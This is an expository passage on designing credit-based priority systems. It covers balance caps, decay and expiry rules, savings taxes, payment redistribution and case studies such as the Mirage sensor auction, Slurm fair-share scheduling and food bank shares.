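A designer who wants to lose only 4 percent of trades needs $C=24$. If the burden of doing a favor is half the benefit of receiving one, the agents will cooperate at that level only if their discount factor is at least 0.9986. If the designer issues 24 credits to less patient agents, they will refuse to work when their balances are high, and the two-agent crash described above can follow.

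Each time the gap between the discount factor $\delta$ and 1 shrinks tenfold, the largest workable $C$ roughly triples. Kawahara (2019), in *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate*, proves a similar result for a favor-exchange game with private information. The total number of chips in the best chip equilibrium grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$, and the efficiency loss shrinks at the corresponding rate. No equilibrium in a much wider class approaches full efficiency faster.

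Less patient agents may do better without a hard limit. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell report that, for an intermediate range of discount factors, the best chip mechanism allows only one outstanding favor, so a player who has helped waits for repayment before helping again. In the two-agent game, this corresponds to $C=1$, and half of all trades do not happen. They describe a better arrangement in which the favor owed shrinks each period that neither player receives income. This works as a softer cap, like the decay rules in the next section. In *Trading favors*, Hopenhayn and Hauser find that in the best equilibrium of a related game, the exchange rate between current and future favors varies with the favors each partner has received.

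These results carry over only partly to priority systems. Elokda and colleagues point out that the classic favor-trading mechanisms reward agents for admitting they can help, and ignore how urgent each request is. The formula $1/(C+1)$ likewise weights every lost trade equally, though losing an urgent one does more harm. Olszewski and Safronov have a version that allows for changing urgency, but it depends in a complicated way on each person's distribution of preferences, so it is hard to use in large groups.

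### Letting the poorest agent serve

A group can also keep balances close together by choosing who gets to earn. Johnson, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2014), in *Analyzing Scrip Systems*, study a rule under which the agent with the fewest credits does the next job. They prove that, for a given supply, no other selection rule produces more welfare if all agents cooperate.

Suppose ten agents share ten credits. If the system chooses workers at random and nobody refuses, 47 percent of requests fail in the long run because the requesting agent has no credits. If the poorest other agent always works, 9 percent fail. Under this second rule, if each agent starts with one credit, no agent ever has more than two, even without a cap.

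Agents in this model have a stronger reason to cooperate than those in the chip game, because the others permanently stop serving any agent that refuses to work. An agent with many credits keeps working when asked, and the agents most likely to drop out are those with few. Under the rule, a poor agent has to do job after job while its richer neighbors spend their credits, and it may decide to leave. Johnson and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, each extra credit makes everyone except its recipient worse off. Beyond some total supply, at least one agent would rather leave than work. This limit rises with patience and with the ratio of a job's value to its cost. With $N$ agents, there is no limit if the ratio is at least $N/\delta$.

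Random selection sometimes supports a larger supply of credits before anyone leaves, which makes it the better rule overall in some of Kash and colleagues' numerical examples. They also consider favoring poorer volunteers, but warn that this weakens the incentive to save and could cause a crash.

### Choosing a cap

For two agents with similar needs, a designer can choose a cap by starting with the fraction of trades the group is willing to lose. Losing no more than 5 percent requires a cap of at least 19. Raising the cap has diminishing returns. Going from 4 to 9 saves 10 percent of trades, and going from 9 to 19 saves another 5 percent. If the designer considers one more credit of possible concentration as harmful as losing one trade in a thousand, the best cap is 31, because raising it to 32 would save fewer than one trade in a thousand.

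The agents may not be patient enough for that cap. If their discount factor is 0.99 and a favor burdens the provider half as much as it benefits the recipient, they will use at most 8 credits. The designer then has to accept losing 11 percent of trades or make favors less burdensome to provide.

When credits are spent in an auction, the right cap depends on the usual price of a round, because a balance buys fewer rounds at higher prices. The cap must also let agents save for large needs. If a lab sometimes needs a shared microscope for 20 rounds at 2 credits each, the cap must be at least 40 credits.

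In a large group where agents earn credits by working, I would set the cap a little above the balance at which ordinary agents choose to stop working, so that it restricts only hoarders. Kash and colleagues show that a designer can estimate these stopping points from the distribution of balances. If many agents are at the cap and few have no credits, needs may be unequal or the supply of credits may be too large, and the designer should check which before raising the cap.

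## Balances that decay

A cap stops a balance at a fixed number. Decay works more gradually, by shrinking unspent balances every round. If $d$ is the fraction lost per round, then

$$\text{next balance}=(1-d)\times\text{balance}+\text{income}.$$

Suppose an agent receives 10 credits per round and $d$ is 5 percent. Its balance can't exceed 200 credits in the long run, because at 200 the decay removes the 10 credits it receives each round. More generally, the ceiling is income per round divided by $d$. An agent that starts with nothing and never spends has about 102 credits after 14 rounds and 180 after 45. Without decay, it would have 140 and 450.

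Savings lose half their value in about 13.5 rounds, which makes it expensive to prepare for emergencies. A credit saved 30 rounds ahead keeps only about 21 percent of its value. If the agent knows that it will need 100 credits in round 30, it can limit the loss by spending freely at first and saving its whole income over the last 14 rounds. But the agent can rarely predict when an emergency will come. To be ready at any time, it has to keep 100 credits in reserve and spend 5 credits per round, half its income, to replace what decays.

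### Why decay needs new income

Decay alone doesn't make balances more equal. Suppose that, of the five labs that share a microscope, lab A has 600 credits and the others have 100 each. After one round of 5 percent decay, A has 570 credits and the others have 95 each, so A's share is still 60 percent. The shares change only when new credits arrive. If each lab now receives 10 credits, A's share drops to 58 percent. If this continues and nobody spends anything, A has 286 of the 1,000 credits after 30 rounds, and all five balances approach 200.

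An administrator could produce the same shares without taking credits from anyone, by increasing the total supply by 5.3 percent each round and dividing the new credits equally among the agents. A would keep its 600 credits, but they would buy less each round. Google's administrators can reduce the value of old savings this way.

The saver's loss and the fall in concentration therefore have the same cause. Other agents receive fresh credits, and savers have to bid against them. If every balance shrank by 5 percent and no new credits arrived, bids would tend to shrink too, and a saver's remaining credits would buy about as much priority as before.

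Decay can't correct unequal incomes. If lab A gets 30 of every 50 new credits and the other labs get 5 each, lab A's ceiling is 600 and each other lab's is 100, the same balances they started with. Payments from other agents also count as income, so an agent that often gives way under pay-to-peer can hold more than its regular allowance would support. Decay makes saving less attractive to all agents by the same factor, so patient agents still save more, but their lead can't grow as large as it would without decay.

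In scrip systems, decay would prevent a hoarder from collecting all the credits. It would also weaken everyone else's reason to work, because a credit earned long before an agent's next request might be nearly worthless by then.

### Baselines and expiry dates

A designer can spare small savings by applying decay only to the part of a balance above some baseline. A designer can also give each credit an expiry date. The table compares the three rules for an agent that receives 10 credits per round. In the last column, the agent keeps 100 credits in reserve and spends the rest.

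| Rule | Highest balance in the long run | Value left after 10 rounds | Value left after 30 rounds | Credits lost per round with a reserve of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% decay of the whole balance | 200 | 60% | 21% | 5 |
| 5% decay above a baseline of 100 | 300 | 100% below the baseline, 60% above | 100% below the baseline, 21% above | 0 |
| Expiry after 20 rounds, oldest credits spent first | 200 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

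Under the expiry rule, the agent keeps its reserve by spending its oldest 10 credits each round, when they are about ten rounds old, and replacing them with new ones. An agent loses credits to expiry only if it stops spending. The rule requires the system to record the age of every credit, and if all credits expire on the same day, agents will rush to use them just before.

A baseline rule reduces concentration even without new income, because only balances above the baseline shrink. With a baseline of 200 in the microscope example, lab A loses 20 credits in the first round and the other labs lose none. However, an agent with several accounts would get several baselines.

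### Mirage

Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley, California, had 148 wireless sensors that outside researchers could also use for experiments. From December 2004, the only way to get time on them was to bid credits in an auction system called Mirage (Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005). A project could, for example, bid for any 64 sensors that measure temperature and humidity, for four consecutive hours at any time in the next day. Mirage ran an auction every hour, sold time up to three days ahead and charged winners what they had bid.

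Most projects started with a baseline balance of 1,000 credits, but two projects run by the lab's own staff started with 2,000 each. After every auction, Mirage divided the winners' payments among all projects in fixed proportions, with a double share for each of the two staff projects. It also collected a savings tax from any project whose balance was above its baseline and divided the proceeds in the same way.

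The tax was introduced because projects could accumulate credits by doing nothing. On PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, a small fraction of users had consumed most of the resources, while many others were idle for long periods. Chun and colleagues expected the same on the sensors. Idle projects would receive part of every payment, and heavy users would eventually have hardly any credits, even when there was little demand. They wanted to reward projects for holding back, but only for a limited time.

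They were right about the idle projects. By April 2005, seven of the 18 registered projects had never used the sensors. If all projects except the two local ones had equal shares, these seven were entitled to 35 percent of the credits that active projects spent.

AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, give the tax rate as 5 percent every four hours. They chose it so that an empty account could recover half its balance within a few days and all of it within a week. They compare the policy to the "use it or lose it" rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration. If the tax applied only to the balance above the baseline, it would halve a project's excess in about 54 hours. The seven idle projects would get 35 percent of the tax back, so their excess would take about 84 hours to halve if no other project had any.

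Over the first four months, projects used 312,148 node hours (one node hour is one sensor for one hour), about 73 percent of what was available. Four projects took more than 75 percent of this time, and one of them took 36 percent. Demand came in bursts before conference deadlines, and Chun and colleagues point out that a project does little harm if it accumulates many node hours when the sensors would otherwise be idle.

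### How users gamed the auction

*Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes four bidding strategies that users tried in those months. At first, all bids were visible. When there was no competition, some users bid far less than the time was worth to them, and one often bid just 1 or 2 credits.

Some users then raised their bids in response to rivals. But users bid once and perhaps revised the bid once, so an auction could close while bids were still too low, and the sensors could go to the wrong project, even though in theory the user with the greatest need will eventually bid the most.

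The third strategy exploited the three-day booking window. When the window was full, only one new hour opened each hour. A user who wanted 16 hours could get them as soon as 16 new hours had opened, before Mirage could evaluate a bid for 32 hours, however high that bid was. As more users learned this, the winning blocks shrank to two hours.

At the end of March 2005, Mirage's operators hid current bids and extended the window so that long and short requests would compete at the same time. Within days, somebody found a way around the new rules. Mirage ranked bids by credits per node hour and scheduled them in that order. One project had offered 1,590 credits for 97 sensors for 32 hours, or 0.51 per node hour. Another user offered 130 credits for only 40 sensors for four hours, or 0.81 per node hour, and so ranked first. The remaining 57 sensors were useless to anyone who needed all 97, so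 the same user got them with bids of 5 credits and 1 credit. The user ended up with 97 sensors for four hours at 0.35 credits per node hour, less than the project had offered. Ng and colleagues call this an "auction sandwich attack."

None of these strategies requires a large balance, so a savings tax can't prevent them. In the last two, a user shut others out by exploiting the order in which Mirage considered bids. Ng and colleagues suggest fixing the sandwich attack by allowing each user only one outstanding bid, or by replacing the ranking with a method that looks for the best combination of bids.

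### Did the savings tax work?

Nobody knows how different savings tax rates compare. AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (2007) claim in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* that careful use of a savings tax "ameliorates the budget disparities" caused by very uneven usage. But Ng (2011) wrote in *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems* that the data needed to compare tax rates "was not collected properly for analysis." Ng co-authored the earlier report, so this admission carries some weight.

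The usage figures can't settle the question. Mirage kept the same currency policy throughout the four months, so there is no untaxed period for comparison. The figures also measure hours of sensor time, while the tax applies to balances. A project that never bids uses no sensor time whether or not it pays tax. The tax would matter if such a project started bidding before a deadline with a huge balance, or if heavy users ran out of credits in a quiet month, but usage totals don't show whether either happened.

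Replaying the old bids under a different policy wouldn't help much, because people might have bid differently under that policy, or not at all. AuYoung and colleagues raise this problem in their 2008 chapter. They also used the tax in Bellagio, a similar auction on PlanetLab, but it attracted only 23 bids because users already got a free share of every machine.

A simulation could compare policies directly. Ng simulated several ways of distributing credits but left out the tax, because none of the simulated agents hoarded. Ng suggests modelling a hoarder as an agent that bids the minimum for most jobs and its entire balance for the most valuable ones. This is close to how a designer would want agents to behave, if valuable jobs come along often enough.

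In one recorded bid, a project offered 1,590 credits a few days before a conference deadline. It was not one of the two local projects, so its baseline was 1,000. Unless Mirage accepted bids larger than a project's balance, this project had saved at least 590 credits above its baseline, which suggests that the tax left room for short-term saving. Because any excess halved every 54 hours, most of those credits had probably arrived quite recently.

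### Forgetting past use

Computing clusters often get a similar effect by decaying records of use instead of credits. Slurm, a program that decides which jobs run next on a shared cluster, bases part of each job's priority on a fair-share factor. *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, a documentation page from Slurm's developer SchedMD, defines this factor as the difference between the portion of the computing resource promised and the amount consumed. Users who have had less than their portion move ahead of those who have had more.

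Recent use counts more than old use. Schoenfelder (2021), in *What is "current_period" in fairshare calculation?*, quotes the formula for recorded usage:

$$U=U_0+D\,U_1+D^2U_2+\dots$$

Here $U_0$ is usage in the current period, $U_1$ is usage in the period before, and $D$ is a number between 0 and 1. This is the same decay rule, with usage in place of income and $D$ in place of $1-d$. Recorded usage also has a ceiling. With a half-life of seven days, a user who consumes the same amount every day never has more than about 10.6 days' worth on record.

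Nobody can hoard priority under this rule. After four idle weeks, only 6 percent of a user's old consumption still counts, so another idle month would gain almost nothing. But users also can't choose when to draw on a good record. If two users have the same record and the same promised share, the fair-share factor ranks them equally, even if one has a deadline tomorrow.

Administrators disagree about how long past usage should count. Bennett (2020), in *Multifactor priority configuration*, gives seven days as the default half-life and argues for tying it to the longest job allowed. If jobs can run for 14 days, their usage should count for about that long. Djohari (2020), in the same discussion, reports choosing a one-day half-life so that heavy users face only a small penalty, but recommends longer settings for busier clusters. In SchedMD's *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025), the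 developer calculates that a one-day half-life removes 96.9 percent of an idle user's recorded usage in five days. According to GSI's *Multifactor Priorities*, a guide from a German physics laboratory, administrators can also turn decay off by setting the half-life to zero. They can reset the counters at regular intervals instead, which works like a shared expiry date.

When past use decays quickly, users who gave way to others gain little priority in return. Suppose one team fills a cluster for a week before its deadline while another waits, and both are then idle for a week. With a seven-day half-life, half of the first team's use still counts against it, so the second team has a clear advantage. With a one-day half-life, less than 1 percent still counts, so the second team gains almost no advantage from having waited.

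### Favors, licenses and money

Decay also appears in models of two people who trade favors. A chip always buys one favor, however long its owner keeps it, but Hopenhayn and Hauser let entitlements to future favors gain or lose value over time. Under a hard limit on debt, a player may wait a long time before helping again, because the other may have no opportunity to repay. Debts that shrink, as in Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's model, shorten that wait. But if debts shrink too quickly, players have little reason to do favors.

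Weyl and Zhang's *Depreciating Licenses* (2022) applies decay to the right to use a resource, such as a band of radio frequencies. In effect, a fixed fraction of the license goes back to the issuer each period, and the holder has to buy it back to keep using the resource. If the fraction is 10 percent and the license's market price is 100, keeping it costs 10 and selling it brings in 90. A holder who doesn't value the license highly will therefore tend to sell.

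This could help with the long microscope bookings described earlier, which gave agents control without a large balance. A decaying booking would cost more the longer an agent kept it, whereas decaying credits would not affect a booking already paid for. However, a holder who improves the resource keeps only part of the resulting increase in value. A faster decay rate makes it easier for better users to take over but discourages the current holder from investing.

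Economists call a charge on holding money demurrage. Silvio Gesell, a merchant and economic theorist, proposed in *The Natural Economic Order* (1916) that banknotes should lose a thousandth of their face value every week, so that nobody could gain by holding money back. Circles, a digital currency, issues one unit per hour to each member and reduces balances by 7 percent a year. A member who has no other income and never spends approaches a ceiling of about 121,000 units, so early members can't stay ahead of later ones just by saving what they were issued. A shop can hold much more because it also receives payments from customers.

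These rates are much slower than those in computing systems. One of Gesell's notes would lose half its value in about 13 years and a Circles unit in about nine and a half, compared with 54 hours for savings above the baseline in Mirage. People can also escape demurrage by buying something that lasts, such as land or gold. Priority credits buy only priority, so an agent can avoid the loss only by using the resource.

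### Spending on low-value uses

The obvious objection to decay is that it pushes agents to spend credits on needs that could have waited. If balances decay by 5 percent per round and prices are stable, even a perfectly patient agent will save a credit for a need 30 rounds away only if that need is worth at least 4.7 times as much per credit as a current one. If the agent's discount factor is 0.98 per round, the later need must be worth at least 8.5 times as much.

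Decay does its damage in contested rounds. Suppose lab A has 100 credits that are losing value and bids 10 for a routine measurement. Lab B urgently needs the same round but has only 8 credits, so it has to wait. B may have saved for exactly this purpose and lost most of its savings to decay, so its low balance doesn't mean its need is less important.

Slower decay reduces the problem but allows larger balances. The table shows this tradeoff for an agent that earns 10 credits per round.

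| Decay per round | Half-life in rounds | Ceiling on the balance | Value left after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 2% | 34 | 500 | 55% |
| 5% | 13.5 | 200 | 21% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 100 | 4% |

If urgent needs come about every 30 rounds, none of these rates works very well. At 1 percent, an agent keeps most of its savings until the next emergency, but it can accumulate 100 rounds' worth of income. At 10 percent, agents can't build up large balances, but they also can't save enough to prepare seriously for an emergency.

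A baseline makes the choice easier. If the designer sets it at the number of credits needed for the largest emergency that agents ordinarily face, agents can save for that emergency without losing any credits, and only the excess decays. For example, if the emergency takes 100 credits, a 5 percent decay rate above a baseline of 100 preserves the whole reserve and still limits the agent to 300 credits. An agent above the baseline will still be tempted to spend its excess on trivial needs, but it can do so without touching its reserve.

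## Redistributing payments and balances

Decay shrinks a saver's balance, but other agents still need new income to gain credits. A designer can also transfer credits between agents, either by sharing out the payments they make for priority or by taxing their balances. A tax redistributes saved credits, while sharing payments redistributes only the credits agents choose to spend, so a hoarder keeps its savings and also collects a share.

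Suppose 200 agents start with equal balances. Each round, 199 of them pay a tenth of their credits into a pool, and the last agent, a hoarder, spends nothing. The table shows the hoarder's final share of all credits.

| How the pool pays out | No tax | 1 percent tax on all balances, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100% (half after about 1,400 rounds) | 5% |
| In proportion to balances | 100% (half after about 55 rounds) | 90% |

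Sharing payments equally slows the hoarder but doesn't stop it. A small tax stops it, as long as the pool doesn't return payments to the agents who already hold the most. Even with the tax, the hoarder holds ten times the average balance.

### Paying one opponent or everyone

In the junction game, Elokda and colleagues compared paying the winner's bid to its opponent (pay-to-peer) with sharing it among all agents (pay-to-pool). The average balance was 10 credits. An agent's urgency was usually 1 and occasionally 10, and agents often knew one contest ahead that an urgent trip was coming. The researchers computed equilibrium bids for a range of discount factors, then simulated 200 agents with 1,000 contests each, ten times.

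At every discount factor tested, pay-to-pool was more efficient and made both access and average losses more equal across agents. But the gap was wide only when agents were short-sighted. With patient agents, both rules came close to the efficiency of a planner who knows everyone's urgency and always favors the more urgent agent. They also gave much more equal access than that planner would.

The difference arises because, with pay-to-peer and a discount factor of 0.7, many agents have few credits left when an urgent trip comes up, and they lose to opponents who are in no hurry. Pay-to-pool gives everyone a regular income, so most urgent agents have enough credits to outbid an opponent who isn't urgent. At a discount factor of 0.99, agents avoid the problem by bidding sparingly, so pay-to-pool helps less.

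The pool helps even if agents don't care about the future and bid everything they have. Under pay-to-peer, as described earlier, all credits then end up with one agent and the system works like a coin toss. Under pay-to-pool, a winner drops to zero and then receives its share of the pool, say $s$ credits. After one loss it has $2s$, after two losses $3s$, and so on. Its balance therefore grows with each round since its last win, so the agent that has waited longer bids more.

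If everyone plays once per round, an agent that has just won has a 25 percent chance of winning its next contest. The chance rises to 69 percent after one loss and 93 percent after two. Agents take turns fairly reliably, although the bids contain no information about who is in a hurry.

Elokda and colleagues also computed an equilibrium under pay-to-pool for agents with unlimited patience, who weigh all future rounds equally. These agents bid 1 credit when urgent and 0 otherwise, however many credits they have. Efficiency remains good, but many urgent agents have no credits, and access becomes much less equal. The researchers suggest a tax or an expiry date to discourage this saving.

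### Patient and impatient agents together

In another test, half the agents had a discount factor of 0.7 and the other, more patient half had 0.99. Under pay-to-pool, the patient agents bid slightly less and accumulated far more credits. They also won more contests and had lower average losses, though Elokda and colleagues call the disparity "reasonably small".

The patient agents win more often because they pay less for each win. Once the distribution of balances has settled, both halves receive the same income from the pool, so they must also spend the same amount on average. The patient half's extra credits serve mainly as a reserve that keeps it from running out when a trip is urgent.

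Elokda and colleagues then added a progressive tax, one whose rate rises with the balance. In each round an agent with balance $k$ pays

$$h(k)=0.005\,k^2,$$

and all agents share the proceeds equally. An agent with 10 credits pays 0.5, or 5 percent of its balance. One with 20 credits pays 2, or 10 percent, and one with 40 pays 8, or 20 percent. The tax makes it less attractive for patient agents to hold large balances and passes some of their credits to the impatient half. In the simulated equilibrium, this evened out the difference in access and average losses.

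A designer who copies the formula should adjust the 0.005 coefficient for the number of credits in circulation. If the supply doubles, halving the coefficient keeps the rates the same. The rate also needs an upper limit, because an agent with more than 200 credits would otherwise owe more than it has.

Whether the disparity needs correcting depends on its cause. Elokda and colleagues mention two possible reasons for a low discount factor. Some agents may expect to leave the system soon, so it makes sense for them to spend early. Others may stay as long as anyone else but plan badly. The case for a tax is stronger for the second group, because more skillful bidders would otherwise keep gaining access at their expense for as long as they stayed.

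### Agents who are urgent more often

An agent might also try to get more of the resource by having, or claiming to have, urgent needs more often. In another test, ordinary agents had highly urgent needs 10 percent of the time, and a second group had them 20 or 50 percent of the time. The table compares pay-to-pool with the planner who knows everyone's urgency.

| Size of the second group | How often it is highly urgent | Contests won under pay-to-pool: ordinary agents, second group | Contests won under the planner: ordinary agents, second group |
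|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of agents | 20% | 50.3%, 47.3% | 49.5%, 54.5% |
| 10% of agents | 50% | 50.7%, 43.6% | 48.0%, 68.0% |
| 50% of agents | 20% | 52.6%, 47.4% | 47.5%, 52.5% |
| 50% of agents | 50% | 53.8%, 46.2% | 40.0%, 60.0% |

The often-urgent agents win more contests than the others under the planner but slightly fewer under pay-to-pool, because everyone has the same income and the often-urgent agents tend to compete when they have to bid high. We calculate from the figures that agents who are urgent half the time pay about 16 percent more per win than ordinary agents.

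This protects a group from members who treat every trip as an emergency. But it also gives no extra access to an agent with more genuine emergencies, such as an ambulance service. A designer who wants to favor such an agent must do so deliberately, for example by giving it a larger share of the pool.

### The critical tax rate

The yard-sale model lets us calculate exactly how high a tax on balances must be to keep one agent from holding a large part of all credits. Boghosian and colleagues add a flat tax to the model, taking the same fraction of every agent's wealth and paying the proceeds back in equal shares. This moves wealth from agents above the average to agents below it.

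In the version where the coin favors the richer agent, the bias alone makes the richest agent's share $c$ grow at a rate of $\zeta c(1-c)$. A tax at rate $\tau$ removes $\tau c$, and in a large population almost none of this comes back to the agent that paid it. Its share therefore changes according to

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\zeta c(1-c)-\tau c,$$

and it stops changing at

$$c=1-\frac{\tau}{\zeta}.$$

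If the bias $\zeta$ is 4 percent per unit of time, a tax of 1 percent leaves one agent with 75 percent of all wealth. A tax of 2 percent leaves it with 50 percent, and a tax of 3 percent with 25 percent. At 4 percent, the critical rate, no agent in a large population keeps a noticeable fraction of the total. If the coin is fair, the critical rate is zero, so any positive flat tax prevents this concentration.

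The formula also explains the 90 percent in the hoarder table. When a pool returns payments in proportion to balances, and everyone else spends a tenth of their credits each round, the hoarder's share grows by $0.1\,c(1-c)$ per round. This is the same equation with a bias of 10 percent, so a 1 percent tax leaves the hoarder with 90 percent of the credits. Preventing concentration altogether would require a 10 percent tax.

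Concentration here declines gradually as the tax rate rises, because the bias depends on the wealth gap between the two agents. In the earlier version by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer agent has a fixed advantage, however small its lead. Boghosian and colleagues note that crossing the critical point in that version takes the population straight to a state where one agent holds everything. A designer who lowered the tax gradually might see no warning before this happened.

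The threshold is also less sharp in small groups. Boghosian and colleagues simulated populations of 64, 128, 256 and 512 agents, and the richest agent's share followed the formula more closely as the population grew. With a few dozen agents, a tax well above the critical rate would be prudent.

Preventing one agent from holding a large share of everything is much easier than making balances equal. For the model with a fair coin, Boghosian and colleagues fitted a formula that links the long-run Gini coefficient to the tax rate. If agents stake 10 percent of the poorer agent's balance each time, the formula implies that a tax of about 0.23 percent per transaction gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5. Reducing it to 0.25 takes a tax of about 1.5 percent, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 9.5 percent. Halving the stake cuts the required tax to a quarter.

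These rates don't apply directly to the junction game, where winners pay losers and a large balance doesn't improve the odds of earning more. A designer can still use the general method, which is to estimate how fast the largest balances grow relative to the rest and then set a tax that takes at least as much.

### Rising rates and exemptions

*The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (Polk and Boghosian, 2020) extends the critical rate to taxes that vary with wealth. Only the rate that the very richest pay determines whether one agent keeps a finite share of all credits. If the bias is 2 percent, and agents pay 5 percent on their first 100 credits but only 1 percent on the rest, one agent in a large population will end up with half of all credits, even though most agents pay 5 percent. A tax that exempts most agents can prevent this if its top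 rate is above 2 percent.

Polk and Boghosian also show that debt makes concentration worse. Suppose the average balance is 10 credits, agents may owe up to 5, and the top tax rate is half the bias. One agent would then hold 75 percent of all credits, compared with 50 percent if debt were not allowed, partly because other agents have negative balances. A designer who lets agents borrow to cover an emergency may therefore want a higher tax on large balances.

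A tax exemption for small balances, meant to protect ordinary savers, can increase inequality. Lima, Vieira and Anteneodo (2020), in *Nonlinear redistribution of wealth from a stochastic approach*, studied taxes on the part of an agent's wealth above a threshold in the yard-sale model with a fair coin. At a fixed tax rate, raising the threshold barely affects long-run inequality and can even increase it, because the tax collects less to share out. If the rate rises to keep the total payout constant, a higher threshold reduces inequality, but beyond a certain threshold too little wealth remains above it for any rate to raise the required amount.

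The five balances used earlier to illustrate the Gini coefficient (2, 4, 6, 8 and 30) show the immediate effect of redistribution. Each row shows the result of applying a tax once and sharing the proceeds equally.

| Tax | Credits collected | Poorest agent's new balance | Richest agent's new balance | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 30 | 0.48 |
| 10% of the whole balance | 5 | 2.8 | 28 | 0.43 |
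| 10% of the part above 10 credits | 2 | 2.4 | 28.4 | 0.45 |
| 25% of the part above 10 credits | 5 | 3 | 26 | 0.40 |
| 0.005 × balance² | 5.1 | 3 | 26.5 | 0.41 |

At the same 10 percent rate, the exemption leaves the poorest agent worse off than the flat tax does. It becomes the better choice when the rate rises to 25 percent. The progressive tax from the junction game has nearly the same effect as the 25 percent tax, and it has no threshold that agents might try to stay just below.

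Lima and colleagues also found that, at moderate rates, both exemptions and progressive taxes can split the population into a poor group and a rich group, with fewer agents in between. The Gini coefficient doesn't show this split, so a designer needs to look at the full distribution to detect it.

### Dividing the proceeds

A tax also needs a rule for who receives the proceeds. In the microscope example, lab A has 600 credits and the other four labs have 100 each. Suppose a flat tax collects 10 percent of every balance each round, for a total of 100 credits. The table shows A's position under three rules if nobody spends anything.

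| How the labs share the proceeds | A receives | A's balance after one round | A's balance in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 20 | 560 | 200 |
| By fixed weights, with 40% for A | 40 | 580 | 400 |
| In proportion to balances | 60 | 600 | 600 |

If labs share the tax revenue in proportion to their balances, each gets back exactly what it paid, and the tax has no effect. Sharing it by fixed weights instead moves balances towards the division the designer chose. If lab A serves twice as many researchers as any other lab, a 40 percent share might be too generous, but the designer has to justify it, and A can't raise its weight by saving credits.

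Weights have the same effect on payments. In the 2025 version of their model, Elokda and colleagues give each user an access weight and divide each round's payments among users in proportion to their weights. In equilibrium, a user's average spending equals their share of the payments, so a user with twice the weight can spend twice as much in the long run. The researchers suggest that emergency care workers might deserve a higher weight for priority lanes.

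Under certain conditions, this equilibrium maximizes Nash welfare, which, with equal weights, is the product of all users' gains compared with having no access. If one driver multiplies all its urgency figures by ten, the product becomes ten times as large for every allocation. The ranking of allocations stays the same, so the driver gains nothing from this kind of exaggeration, whereas it would benefit if allocations were ranked by the sum of gains.

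Elokda and colleagues illustrate the difference with 9,000 drivers who share a highway every morning. The priority lanes have room for 1,800 of them, and everyone would prefer to leave at about nine o'clock. Some drivers always have an urgency of 2. Others have the same average but reach an urgency of 9 on one day in eight. Maximizing the sum of gains never admits the steady drivers to the priority lanes, because enough others always have a higher urgency. Maximizing Nash welfare lets the two groups trade, so the drivers with occasional emergencies get more of the popular times and give up much of their share of the less popular times to the steady drivers.

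Equal sharing can still let credits pile up with users who want only an unpopular resource. If such a user receives 2 credits a day from the pool and pays 1 for an unpopular lane, it gains a credit every day. Elokda and colleagues say a designer can solve this by setting a balance above which a user receives no more from the pool. The surplus then goes to users who are short of credits. The user who wants only the unpopular lane loses nothing, because its balance stays near the limit and it can still afford the lane.

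### Food banks

Feeding America, the national network that runs the food bank auctions described earlier, uses weights of this kind. Each food bank's share of the day's payments depends on how many clients it serves.

A food bank's income therefore depends on the need in its area and on how much all the food banks spend, but not on its savings. Suppose winners pay 50,000 shares on a typical day. A food bank with 1 percent of all clients receives 500 shares, and one with 10 percent receives 5,000. The large food bank can buy ten times as much food, but it also has ten times as many people to feed.

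This protects a small food bank's income per client, and saving lets it compete for large donations. If a truckload of food costs 4,000 shares, the small food bank can afford one every eight days, and the large one can afford ten in that time. Each of the small food bank's shares is worth as much in a bid as anyone else's. A limit on balances, or a steep tax on them, would hurt the small food bank more than the large one, because the small one depends more on saving to buy a whole truckload.

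The system also makes it hard for a large food bank to keep control. A food bank that serves 10 percent of clients recovers only 10 percent of what it spends, so it can outbid everyone else only until its savings run out.

In their earlier paper, Elokda and colleagues called this the only real-world karma-like system they knew of. They report that it is considered a major success, because food banks participate actively and donations move between them more freely than before. This is good evidence that food banks find the currency useful, but weaker evidence about concentration, since a busy market can still serve some members much better than others. A direct test would compare how much food small and large food banks obtain per client, adjusted for quality.

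Elokda and colleagues also criticize a theoretical model of the food bank system for simplifying how food banks bid. The model doesn't fully capture each food bank's daily decision about how many shares to spend now and how many to keep for later needs. Its predictions about hoarding would therefore need checking against actual balances.

### Does sharing reward idleness?

Under pay-to-pool, an agent can collect credits without doing anything, which others may find unfair. The idle projects in Mirage gained credits this way. But pay-to-peer can reward passive agents even more.

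Suppose one agent in the junction game always bids 0 and gives way, while everyone else bids 6 or 2 with equal probability. Under pay-to-peer, the passive agent receives its opponent's bid, which averages 4 credits per contest. Under pay-to-pool, winners pay an average of 5 credits, or 2.5 for each of the two agents in a contest. The passive agent therefore earns 60 percent more under pay-to-peer. However, pay-to-peer has the advantage of paying nothing to agents who don't turn up, whereas a pool that pays everyone would still give them 2.5 credits per round.

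Limiting payments to agents who take part would not reliably exclude idle ones, because an idle agent can easily enter every contest and bid 0. Such an agent also may not have done anything wrong, since it has left the resource to others, which is what the credits are supposed to reward. It becomes a problem if it later spends a huge balance all at once, so limiting or taxing balances is more effective than judging whether each agent deserved its share.

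With equal shares, an agent may open extra accounts to collect more. Client-based weights avoid this problem because a food bank that splits in two has to divide its clients between the halves and gains nothing.

### Who keeps the accounts?

Under pay-to-peer, the two agents in a contest can settle a payment between themselves. Pay-to-pool requires someone to track the pool and pay it out, which Elokda and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. When agents are patient, the two rules perform almost equally well, so a designer who wants to avoid a central operator can choose pay-to-peer. When agents are short-sighted, the pool is more likely to justify the extra administration.

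If the system uses only whole credits, the operator also has to handle fractions. For example, when the pool comes to 2.4 credits per agent, Elokda and colleagues give 2 credits to a random 60 percent of agents and 3 to the rest.

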